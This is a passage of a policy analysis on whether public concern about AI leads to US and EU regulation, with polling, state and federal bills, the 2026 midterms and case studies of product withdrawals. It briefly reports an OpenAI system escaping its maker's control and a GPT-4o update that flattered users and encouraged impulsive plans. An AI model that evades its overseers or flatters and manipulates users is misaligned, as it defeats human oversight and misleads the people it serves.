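The evidence for public pressure is weakest on how highly people prioritize AI. In Fox News's May poll, nearly eight in ten voters said it was extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, but people can call any number of issues urgent without having to choose among them. Navigator Research found that Americans increasingly want the president and Congress to make AI a priority, though they still rank it behind inflation and the economy. Of the voters AIPI polled, 74% expect AI to become a more important political issue.

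Public support for regulating AI can affect an election even if only a minority would change their vote over it. Navigator's figures were 66% for more regulation and 12% for less. If one in twenty people on each side would change their vote over the issue, supporters of regulation would move about 3.3% of votes and opponents 0.6%. That could decide a close election but would make no difference in a safe seat. If only one in a hundred would change their vote, the net effect would be about half a percentage point.

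Those voters would also need a candidate to support. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% thought neither party would do a good job.

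## Whether public concern becomes regulation

Most Americans would want the company in the example to finish its six weeks of tests, but the company does not have to until a law requires it. People have to want rules and care enough about them that a politician gains by acting. Somebody then has to write a workable bill, the bill has to survive lobbying, and an agency has to enforce the resulting law.

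If each of these six steps independently had an 80% chance of success, all six would succeed about 26% of the time. At 60% each, all six would succeed about 5% of the time. The steps are not independent, because a very popular bill is also harder to lobby against. Still, the arithmetic shows how a demand that most people share can fail to produce a law.

### How closely policy follows opinion

In *The Public as Thermostat* (1995), the political scientist Christopher Wlezien argued that people judge policy by comparing it with what the government already does. If P\* is the amount of regulation they want and P is the amount they have, the demand for more is

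R = P\* − P

Politicians who want votes add regulation when the public wants more than it has. Demand for more then falls, even if nobody has changed their mind about the ideal amount. Wlezien found this pattern in American opinion on defence and social spending, and his later work with Stuart Soroka suggests that governments respond most on the issues people care about most.

The 68% of Americans who say that the government has done too little to regulate AI are reporting R. Even a weak first law could reduce that figure a good deal, since few people would read it. A voluntary promise could also reduce it by persuading people that P had risen when it had not.

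Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page were much more pessimistic about public influence in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They compared 1,779 proposed policy changes between 1981 and 2002 with the views of average citizens, affluent citizens and organised interest groups. After accounting for the views of the other two groups, they found that the views of average citizens had almost no effect on what the government did. Even when about 80% of the public wanted a new policy, the government adopted it only about 43% of the time.

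Critics point out that average and affluent Americans usually want the same things, which makes it difficult to tell whose views influenced policy. *When Do the Rich Win?* (Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, 2017) found that the two groups disagreed on only 185 of the proposals. The affluent got their way only slightly more often, on 53% of those proposals compared with 47% for the middle class. But this criticism concerns the power of the rich, not the advantage of those who want to keep things as they are. That advantage probably matters more for AI, because the law does not yet require most of the tests people want.

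### What the states have passed

Most American rules on frontier AI come from the states. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. Technology companies lobbied hard against it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed SB 53, which mainly requires disclosure.

New York's RAISE Act became milder too. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That ban was the part most relevant to the last six weeks of testing. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on changes that removed the ban and brought the act close to California's law. From January 2027, large developers will have to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents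 within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Illinois's SB 315 is also a frontier safety law. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that a federal bill would take over the frontier safety laws of all three states.

California's SB 813 and AB 1405 concern who checks AI developers. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models and given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits. AB 1405 would create a state register of AI auditors and set standards for their independence. OpenAI and Anthropic backed both bills. In those versions, neither bill would have required developers to submit models for testing. SB 813 could also lower L, the company's loss from an accident, so certifiers would have to require the tests that fear of a lawsuit no longer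 encouraged.

There is little evidence that public concern produced these measures. Supporters cited favourable polls, but few voters ranked AI among their main worries when legislators wrote the bills. Public concern probably made it politically safe to vote for a bill, but it did much less to protect the strict parts once governors and companies began to bargain over them.

### Why Washington could not stop the states

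The public has had more success when it wanted to block something. In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from enforcing AI laws for ten years, and the Senate's version tied federal broadband money to compliance. Forty state attorneys general objected, as did many governors and child-safety groups. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee negotiated a compromise, abandoned it, and moved to delete the provision, which the Senate voted to do on 1 July by 99 to 1.

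Senators were less united than the vote suggests. Once the compromise had collapsed, even the moratorium's main champion, Ted Cruz, voted to delete it. Opponents also had mixed motives, since a governor may resent federal interference without worrying about AI. But many of them talked about children, fraud and artists' voices, which are subjects that worry voters. They also had the easier task, because deleting the provision left existing state laws in place.

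Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) recounts a second failed attempt to restrict state AI laws, through the annual defence bill. President Donald Trump then acted alone, issuing an executive order that told agencies to challenge "onerous" state AI laws and threatened to withhold federal money (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Governors and lawmakers from both parties objected, including Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis. By May 2026, the Justice Department had set up a team to sue states, but much of the other work had stalled, according to The National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* (2026).

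Large technology firms were still lobbying for a single federal standard to replace state laws. Policy analysts at a May 2026 discussion said this lobbying was growing, and one warned that a federal standard would become harder to achieve with every new state law (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands*, 2026).

### A federal bill and what it would cost to break it

In June 2026 two members of the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, offered a 269-page draft that would have stopped states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models. In return, it would have put federal duties on the largest developers. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the draft would have required a company with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety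 plan and disclose its risk assessments before releasing a model. Independent auditors would have checked every six months that the company was following its plan. The draft defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in property damage, through weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or harmful autonomous action.

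The maximum fine was $1 million per violation per day. If the company in the example released its model six weeks early, in breach of its own plan, and was fined the maximum for one violation on each of those 42 days, it would pay $42 million. Avoiding that fine would raise the value of waiting for the tests from $100 million to $142 million. With a rival close behind, delay would cost $300 million, so the company would still release early.

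The law could work better than this suggests, because it would also bind the rival. If both companies expected each other to finish their tests, delay might cost each only $60 million, as it did when no rival was close, and neither would need much persuading to wait. The greater weakness is that each company writes its own plan. A company that found six weeks inconvenient could promise two instead, and it would pass its audit as long as it kept that promise.

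Several groups that wanted regulation disliked the trade. Tech Times reported that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours and that labour unions and consumer advocates opposed it. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Public concern can therefore create demand for a federal law but also make a compromise harder to pass, if people think the states protect them better.

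Obernolte and Trahan split the package up, partly because a single bill might have had to go through eight committees. They put the safety rules in the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced on 23 July. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes duties that vary with a developer's size, including independent audits and incident reports. According to the Los Angeles Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026), the bill appeared in the same week as news that an OpenAI system had escaped its maker's control. The June draft already contained the bill's main ideas, so the incident did not inspire the bill, though it may have won it attention. In September Obernolte was still hoping for a first committee hearing in November, and in Saxena's account he called the process "frustratingly slow".

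### From mandatory review to a voluntary accord

In early May 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model raised fears about cyberattacks, White House officials discussed requiring developers to get government clearance before releasing certain models. One of Trump's economic advisers compared the idea to the approval of new drugs. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) explains that the order Trump signed on 2 June set up a voluntary review instead. Newsday reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed it.

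That episode offers little evidence that public fear leads to regulation. Officials seem to have acted on a specific security problem that specialists had described to them, and the public's general worry did not save the compulsory version.

The White House accord of 29 September has a more plausible link to public concern. Trump and the heads of six companies signed it five weeks before the midterm elections, after a summer of incidents. At the time, 67% of Americans disapproved of his handling of AI, the Los Angeles Times reported. The accord's text, quoted at length in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), mentions building trust with the public. This does not prove that polls caused the accord. The companies also had their own reasons to want one, including the chance to avoid a law.

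The accord describes four layers of oversight: technical controls on the models, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor and no testing method. Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

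In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official who negotiated binding security agreements with companies examines the pact's wording. The signatories "believe" that each company "should" adopt the controls. A government lawyer would strike out both words because nobody can show that a company has broken such a promise. The companies use "will" only when they promise to meet regularly to discuss standards.

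By December the promises were somewhat firmer. CNA reported that the companies would form their internal teams by the end of the month and aim to have their board committees review compliance by the end of January. These deadlines let outsiders see which companies miss them, but the company with six weeks of tests left could meet every deadline and still release early without breaking any law.

### The November 2026 elections

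Until the midterms, politicians had little evidence that they could lose their seats over AI. The industry spent money on politics to make them more afraid of its money than of the voters.

The industry's main network, Leading the Future, wanted light federal regulation. Its largest donations came from the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wanted stricter rules. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) reported that Anthropic had given half of the $80 million raised by Public First's campaign arm. The results below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, which appeared before officials had called two of the races involving Leading the Future.

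| Network | Spending | Candidates backed for Congress | Elected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future (lighter rules) | at least $54 million | 48 | 41 (85%) |
| Public First (stricter rules) | over $63 million | 17 | 10 (59%) |

These success rates are very weak evidence of what voters wanted, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats who would have won anyway. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports The Intercept's finding that the two networks had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races by late October.

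The most famous contest was a Democratic primary in Manhattan in June. Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, the main author of the RAISE Act, and he lost. Public First spent $15 million supporting him, so his loss is weaker evidence that industry money can punish a regulator than people often suggest. The defeat may still have frightened other politicians. It also angered many of OpenAI's employees, and Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million after they objected.

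In some races, the AI industry's political spending achieved less than its donors probably expected. Leading the Future, an industry-funded network, spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who was elected governor of Florida and came out in favour of state AI rules that the network's funders opposed. Two legislators behind state AI laws, Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, won seats in the House with help from Public First.

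Data centres were an issue in more of the contested races. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn't stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes how Gina Hinojosa in Texas and Sherrod Brown in Ohio used the issue against Republican incumbents and won. In South Carolina, which Trump had carried by 18 points, the Republican senator Darline Graham lost despite more than $4 million of support from the industry's network. The article quotes a Republican lobbyist as saying that the party's message about beating China "did not resonate at all in places that it really needed to". That fits the polls in which most people ranked competition with China below keeping AI under control.

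In the NBC exit poll, 23% of voters called data centres crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a major factor, but sources differ on whether the question also covered AI. Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* describes it as a question about data centres, while The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* describes it as one about "AI and data centers". Voters could also call several issues major, and the economy, petrol prices, corruption and democracy ranked higher.

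Concern about AI probably helped Democrats in some close races, but it is unlikely to explain a victory as large as theirs. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports an August poll of 1,000 adults. Among opponents of data centres, 48% planned to vote for the local Democrat and 25% for the Republican. Opposition was still linked to voting intention after the researchers controlled for party and ideology. But one survey cannot rule out that people had already decided to vote Democratic and then adopted the party's view of data centres. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republicans opposed a data centre in their area but still voted mainly for Republicans.

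Politicians may act on their reading of an election even if it is wrong. A former adviser to President Joe Biden told NDTV Profit that members of Congress would now be "much more frightened" of the voters than of the industry's money. If he is right, then whatever caused the election result, it has helped with the third step, in which a politician has to gain by acting.

### What has happened since

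*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats need at least four Republicans to pass an AI law. To override a Trump veto, they would need 11 Republican senators and, if everyone voted, 31 House Republicans. Trump has not softened his position. In a post published within days of the election and quoted in RadarOnline's *Donald Trump Declares He's '100 Percent in Favor of Super Intelligence'* (2026), he promised to work with states that want to expand the technology.

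Trahan has been rewriting the FRONTIER Act, and she may go ahead without Obernolte. Her new version would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one. It would also require companies to report more incidents. If AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement, companies would have to disclose that work and submit it to audits. These changes bring the bill much closer to what safety groups asked for in June. But Obernolte, the bill's Republican author, has not agreed to them, and without him it may be hard to win over four Republicans in the Senate.

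More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed a caucus on AI safety and innovation, and Democrats plan to investigate how AI companies disclose safety incidents. The current proposal that comes closest to forcing a company to wait is from Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, which has called for the government to have the power to halt the deployment of models that pose catastrophic risks.

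In November, though, a scandal involving the head of the chipmaker Nvidia took up much of Congress's attention, and lawmakers' most immediate AI proposals concerned chip sales to China. The Justice Department also announced a task force. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes its job as protecting American AI from foreign states, criminals and fraudsters. The task force has no stated role in checking whether a developer has finished its tests.

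### Europe's route to binding rules

The European Union already has rules that cover model testing, and it began writing them before fear of chatbots was widespread. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than a year and a half before ChatGPT appeared. Legislators added duties for general-purpose models later, after ChatGPT had made the gap in the proposal obvious. Lobbying nearly removed these duties in late 2023, when France, Germany and Italy argued for codes of conduct instead of binding rules on these models. Two of the three countries had promising AI start-ups to protect. The final law kept the duties.

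Developers of the most powerful models must evaluate them, including with simulated attacks, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the fine could reach $600 million. In the example, a fine of that size would be enough to make the company finish its tests even with a rival close behind, if the company expected to be caught and the Commission considered the missing tests a breach.

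The European case suggests that how much voters care about an issue matters less where officials can start a law before it becomes an election issue. The Commission's staff had proposed the Act as part of a general programme of digital regulation, and no equivalent of a Senate minority or a president could block it. Concern about ChatGPT then influenced a law that was already in progress. Concern rose similarly in America, but there was no federal bill in progress for it to strengthen.

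### Whether companies use fear to get the rules they want

One objection is that the companies want the public to be afraid. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often obtain regulation for their own benefit, for instance to keep out competitors. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of doing this by spreading fear.

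Large companies can gain from rules because compliance takes a smaller share of their revenue. An audit that costs $10 million a year takes 2% of revenue at a company that earns $500 million, but only 0.02% at one that earns $50 billion. Companies may also prefer weak rules to none, because a mild federal law can replace stricter state laws or calm the public. Some evidence supports this suspicion. OpenAI and Anthropic backed the California bills on auditors and certification, and they welcomed a federal review that they were free to decline. Representative Sam Liccardo, whose district includes much of Silicon Valley, told Saxena that both the large developers and safety advocates already supported disclosure and outside audits.

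However, the industry has not behaved as if it had one plan. Anthropic's money supported candidates who wanted stricter rules, while OpenAI's president paid to defeat some of them. Companies that had secretly agreed to frighten people into accepting regulation would be unlikely to spend tens of millions of dollars fighting each other over it. The June draft also exempted companies with less than $500 million in revenue from its main duties, which suggests that it was not meant to crush start-ups.

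Encouraging public fear would be dangerous for the companies because they can't control how people respond. Frightened voters have supported bans on data centres, which every developer needs. Concern about AI rose most sharply in the months after ChatGPT appeared. Several heads of AI companies also signed a public statement about the risk of extinction in that period, so the timing does not show whether ChatGPT's release or the statement mattered more.

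A rule can also benefit both its sponsors and the public. The economist Bruce Yandle called the alliances behind such rules "bootleggers and Baptists", because both illegal sellers of alcohol and religious campaigners supported laws that closed bars on Sundays. Whether a rule would make its sponsor do anything new is a better test than the sponsor's motives. Laws that require a company to publish a plan of its own choosing do rather badly on this test. The clause that New York dropped would have done better, because it could have stopped a release that a company wanted.

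### Whether data centres absorb the fear

The other objection is that people direct their fear at what they can see, such as data centres, which a town can often block by a local vote. According to The Free Press Journal, voters in ten states approved 40 of 41 local measures to restrict data centres in November, although other trackers give different totals. No American voter had a comparable chance to decide how long a company must test its models.

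Many of these voters may not have been thinking about AI's dangers. When the researchers in Talking Points Memo asked people to explain in their own words why they opposed a data centre, 28% mentioned the environment and only 13% expressed distrust of AI or its industry. A politician can satisfy many of them without regulating AI models. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas announced a halt to new permits during his campaign, but the state kept issuing some. He lost, but a more convincing halt might have won back voters while leaving every developer free to skip safety tests. A state ban may not even reduce the total number of data centres, since companies can build them in another state.

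Attention to data centres can spread to the companies that use them. CBS News found that voters who expected AI to do more harm than good were also the ones who opposed local data centres, so the two views are at least connected. Bans also give companies something to bargain over. Some voters in the AI Policy Institute's June poll dropped their support for a local ban when the alternative included AI safety rules. A company that needs permission to build may come to accept compulsory testing in return.

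Campaigns can also elect people who care about more than the issue they won on. Few voters complained about AI systems that help build newer AI systems, yet Trahan's new bill would make companies disclose that work and submit to audits of it. Before November, she needed a Republican majority to agree to a vote on such a bill, but her party will control the House from January.

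## Whether public concern changes what AI companies release

No American law yet requires a developer to finish six weeks of safety tests, but AI companies sometimes withdraw or restrict a product anyway. They often do this after bad publicity, but public concern may not be the cause. The company may instead be responding to a lawsuit, trying to avoid action by a regulator, or fixing a fault that its own engineers had found.

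### A test for public influence

The order of events matters most in judging whether public concern changed what a company released, because complaints cannot have caused a change the company had already planned. The company's stated reason is also some evidence, though companies like to present any retreat as their own idea. If a lawsuit or a regulator moved first, the change is better evidence of legal pressure, even if public anger encouraged the lawsuit. The cost of the change helps show how strong the pressure was, since a company gives up little by dropping a feature that earns it nothing. A restriction that the company stops enforcing once reporters lose interest was probably meant mainly to end the bad publicity.

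| Product change | Time from release or announcement | Lawsuit or regulator first? | Cost to the company | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI withdraws a GPT-4o update (2025) | 3 days | No | Very low | Mostly |
| Microsoft delays Recall (2024) | About 3 weeks | Only a regulator's questions | Moderate | Yes |
| xAI limits Grok's image editing (2026) | About 3 weeks | Yes, in several countries | Low | Partly |
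| Character.AI closes open-ended chat to minors (2025) | Over 3 years | Yes, both | High | Disputed |

OpenAI finished releasing the GPT-4o update on 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive plans. Willison wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* that several journalists who wanted to cover the problem had already contacted him. OpenAI adjusted the model's instructions that Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* ends by thanking everyone who spoke up. Of the four cases, this is the closest to a pure response to the public, although OpenAI was also watching its own usage data. The reversal was also easy, because the previous version was ready and the switch took about a day.

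The change in OpenAI's testing matters more than the withdrawal. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off before the launch. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but the release process didn't include a test for it. The few users who tried the update seemed to like it, so OpenAI launched it. Afterwards the company promised to test for sycophancy and to let bad behaviour block a release even when the numbers looked good. Its later safety reports include results on sycophancy, so the promise lasted beyond the news coverage.

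Microsoft's Recall takes frequent screenshots so that a computer's owner can search for anything they have seen on it. Microsoft announced it on 20 May 2024 as a main selling point of a new line of PCs. Britain's data-protection regulator asked Microsoft for information within days, and security researchers who got an early copy running found that other programs could read its records. Microsoft promised to encrypt the records and leave Recall off by default, then pulled it from the launch five days before the PCs went on sale. Most customers got it only in April 2025, with the extra protections.

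Of the four cases, Recall most resembles finishing the six weeks of tests, because Microsoft delayed the launch to fix a fault. But Microsoft risked fairly little by waiting, since no close rival could offer the same thing inside Windows. It had also left out the encryption without pressure from a close rival.

Officials reacted almost as fast as the public to misuse of Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI builds into the social network X, and xAI seems to have done as little as it could at each stage. In late December 2025 users began asking Grok to undress women and children in photographs, and within days several governments demanded explanations. On 9 January X limited image editing to paying subscribers, which a spokesman for the British prime minister said simply made it a premium service. Indonesia and Malaysia then blocked Grok, and Britain's communications regulator opened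 a formal investigation. On 14 January X announced that it would stop all users from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing, and California began its own investigation the same day. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* reports that 35 attorneys general wrote to xAI on 23 January demanding stronger action. Reporters who tested Grok in the following weeks could still get it to make some such images.

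### What it cost Character.AI

Character.AI lets people talk to invented characters, and it was very popular with teenagers. In October 2024 a Florida mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had spent months in intimate conversations with its chatbot. According to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*, the company introduced new protections for minors the day she sued. A year later it announced that nobody under 18 could have open-ended conversations with its characters after 25 November 2025. Movieguide quotes the announcement, in which the company cited recent news reports and questions from regulators.

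When Character.AI decided to ban teens from its chatbots, it already faced several lawsuits, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was looking into seven chatbot companies (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). California had passed a law on companion chatbots that month, and two senators had just proposed banning them for minors. Public anger helped produce much of this pressure, but the decision does not show that anger would have been enough without legal action.

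Character.AI gave up valuable usage when it stopped teens from talking to its chatbots. Sherwood News' *Teens are upset that they can't speak to Character.AI chatbots anymore* reports that the company's younger users visited 26 times a month for about 18 minutes each time. That is nearly eight hours a month, compared with less than an hour and a half for the average ChatGPT user. In Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues*, a lawyer for the families said he had not seen a company take responsibility in this way in 30 years of litigation.

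It is less clear whether the restriction worked. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed six weeks after the change, alleges that children could still reach open-ended chat by entering a false birth date. Other companies did follow with restrictions of their own. Meta cut teenagers off from its AI characters until it had a revised version, according to The Decoder's *Meta shuts down AI character access for minors*. *ChatGPT's stricter teen mode starts rolling out today* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that OpenAI began moving young users into a stricter mode in August 2026. The FTC had been questioning both companies too.

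Kentucky's lawsuit also describes an earlier case in which a public controversy may have made a company more cautious. Character.AI's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had worked on a chatbot at Google. In June 2022 a Google engineer publicly claimed that it was sentient. After the controversy, according to the complaint, Google decided against releasing the chatbot because of unresolved safety concerns. Shazeer later said that large companies worry about products that can say anything, and that a start-up could "just move faster". Fear for its reputation may well have held Google back, but Character.AI, which had much less to lose, released a similar chatbot in September 2022.

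Character.AI settled several families' lawsuits in early 2026 and filed for bankruptcy in October. Its chief executive blamed "legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. The company, once worth more than $1 billion, listed assets of $50 million to $100 million, according to CNA's *Character.AI files for bankruptcy, agrees to sell some assets for $20 million* (2026). But its founders had returned to Google in August 2024, two months before Garcia sued, as part of a licensing deal worth $2.7 billion. Both are defendants in Kentucky's case, so they may still have to pay something. Even so, bankruptcy is a weak deterrent to people who can sell or leave before it happens.

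All four companies changed something, so these cases do not show how often an outcry fails. One failed in March 2023, when tens of thousands of people signed an open letter asking developers to stop training their most powerful models for six months. No leading developer stopped. (The training pauses of 2026 followed incidents in the companies' own systems.)

### Fear without lost customers

ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users when OpenAI withdrew the flattering update and 1.2 billion in September 2026. Over much of that period, the share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives was rising in Quinnipiac's polls. The user figures cover the whole world, and growth might have been faster without the worry, but an executive would see no sign in them that frightened people were leaving.

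Losing a modest number of customers after an accident would add little to a company's incentive to finish its tests. Suppose the company with six weeks of tests left earns $20 billion a year, and a serious accident would cost it 5% of that revenue for one year, on top of the $10 billion it already expects to lose. The accident would then cost $11 billion, so a 1% chance of preventing it would be worth $110 million instead of $100 million. With a rival close behind, delay costs $300 million, so the company still releases early. Lost customers would have to cost it $20 billion, a full year's revenue, before the tests were worth finishing.

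Even a loss of 5% may be an overestimate. PYMNTS's *Character AI Files for Bankruptcy and Signs $20 Million Disney Deal* (2026) reports the trade publication's own finding that people tend to stay with the first chatbot they use and rarely compare it with others. Businesses that buy AI for their staff probably compare more carefully.

The people who fear an AI product are often not its customers. Parents worried about Character.AI, but their children used it. In an interview published in TechCrunch's *Character AI is ending its chatbot experience for kids*, which BusinessGhana reposted, chief executive Karandeep Anand said that earlier protections had already driven away much of the company's under-18 audience. He expected the new restriction to drive away more.

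Something similar happened at OpenAI, where users had liked the sycophantic update in the trial before its release. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a less flattering model in August 2025, many users protested. The company restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days and kept it in ChatGPT until February 2026. Responding closely to customers can therefore make a company less cautious than responding to public opinion polls would.

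### Visible faults and skipped tests

Anyone could take a screenshot of ChatGPT praising a terrible idea or Grok undressing a stranger, but people outside OpenAI couldn't see that the company had no test for sycophancy until it admitted this. In the example, skipping the last six weeks of tests leads to no accident 99 times in 100, so the public usually has no visible failure to react to.

This matters because the least visible faults may be the most dangerous. The experts whom Saeri and colleagues surveyed ranked dangerous capabilities, such as skill at deception or weapons design, among the most severe risks from AI. On average they estimated a 21.5% chance, based on opinion rather than observed frequency, that these capabilities would lead to catastrophe within five years if nobody took further precautions. None of the four product changes concerned such capabilities.

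People can object to a skipped or shortened test if they know what the test is and when it should end. In 2020, when many Americans feared a rushed vaccine, vaccine makers publicly promised to finish their trials. Few people could name a test that an AI model has to pass, so a company that shortens one is unlikely to face similar public pressure.

### Nuclear power before and after Three Mile Island

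Nuclear power is the usual example of fear stopping a technology. On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Little radiation escaped, but the accident frightened the public, and for more than 30 years no American utility started building a newly ordered reactor.

However, utilities' orders had collapsed before the accident, from about 40 reactors in 1973 to two in 1978. Demand for electricity had slowed after the 1973 oil crisis, interest rates had risen, and reactors were costing far more than their builders had planned. Fear of another meltdown could have helped prevent a recovery, but it can't have caused a fall that was nearly complete a year earlier.

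The accident had a clearer effect on reactors that were already running or under construction. The federal regulator held up new licences for about a year and demanded better equipment and training. Before the end of 1979 the industry had also set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects and grades each company's plants. The companies knew that one more accident anywhere could close all their plants, which is the motive Joseph Rees describes in the title of his book about the institute, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). Emergency shutdowns fell from roughly seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one a year by the late 1990s, though the regulator's new rules contributed to the decline and owners also had a financial reason to avoid shutdowns.

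This is probably the best example of public fear making a whole industry more careful, but the industry had hardly any race. Most American utilities were regional monopolies at the time, so they could share safety information without helping a competitor. AI companies compete for the same customers, so they would find it harder to share.

The lack of rivals had not made the utilities careful before the accident. In 1977, a valve stuck open at a similar reactor in Ohio, as one later did at Three Mile Island, and the operators misread what was happening. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors warned colleagues about it, but the warning never reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

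### Why fear stopped Cruise and not Waymo

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The car struck her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about six metres. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Two days later Cruise took its driverless cars off the road nationwide, and in December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business.

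The regulator acted before the company did, so this was mainly a case of legal power. Waymo, which was running similar cars in the same city among the same nervous public, kept its permits. It opened its San Francisco service to everyone in June 2024 and was providing more than 250,000 paid rides a week across several cities by spring 2025. Meanwhile, surveys by the motoring organisation AAA found that 68% of American drivers were afraid of riding in a self-driving car in 2023 and 66% in 2024.

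General fear of self-driving cars hardly changed while Cruise collapsed and its competitor grew. California could punish Cruise alone because each company needed its own permit, which the state could revoke. AI developers need no such permit to release a model in the United States, so public fear may hurt a careless developer no more than a careful one.

### Whether fear makes companies disclose less

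California suspended Cruise partly because, according to the state, the company had not shown officials the part of the video in which the car dragged the woman. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate found that staff had tried to show regulators the full video but had not pointed out the dragging. The firm also criticised Cruise's hostile attitude towards regulators. Executives had been anxious to correct early news reports that blamed the robotaxi for the collision.

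A company that expects an outcry may also decide not to look for faults. With no close rival, the company in the example finishes its tests, because they are worth $100 million and delay costs $60 million. If it had to publish any fault it found, even after repairing it, and the bad publicity would cost it $5 billion, then finding the fault would save $5 billion instead of $10 billion. The tests would be worth only $50 million, less than the cost of delay, so the company would skip them.

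Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite showed in *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (1985) that requiring sellers to disclose test results can lead them not to test at all. When disclosure is voluntary, customers who know that a company has run a test will suspect the worst if it withholds the results, so companies with tolerable results have a reason to publish them. That pressure is weak for AI models because customers rarely know which tests a company has run.

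Public concern may have led Meta to restrict research into the safety of its products. In 2021 a former employee leaked the company's research on how Instagram affected teenagers, which caused a scandal. Four years later, current and former employees told Congress that Meta's lawyers had since restricted research into children's safety in virtual reality. Meta denied suppressing research.

OpenAI did the opposite after the complaints about GPT-4o and disclosed more. Willison thought its first statement rather thin, but three days later it published a much longer account that included its testers' doubts and the missing test. It also promised to announce even small updates and explain their known limitations. Being candid was fairly safe by then, because the fault was already public and the company had removed it. Publishing the testers' doubts before the launch would have been much riskier.

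Software companies have partly solved this problem by getting time to fix faults before the public learns of them. Researchers who find a security hole commonly tell the maker in private and give it about 90 days to fix the hole before they publish. An AI company could report a dangerous test result to an outside auditor on similar terms. A repaired fault would then do much less damage to the reputation of the company in the example. If that damage fell from $5 billion to $1 billion, the tests would be worth $90 million and the company would finish them.

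## Whether competition lowers safety: experiments and other industries

Microsoft delayed Recall in 2024, when no close rival could offer the same thing, and nobody can test whether it would still have waited if it had faced one. Experimenters can come closer to such a test by giving some participants a competitor and others none. Economists can also come closer by comparing streets with different numbers of competitors, or by studying what happens when a change in the law suddenly adds more.

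### An AI race between strangers

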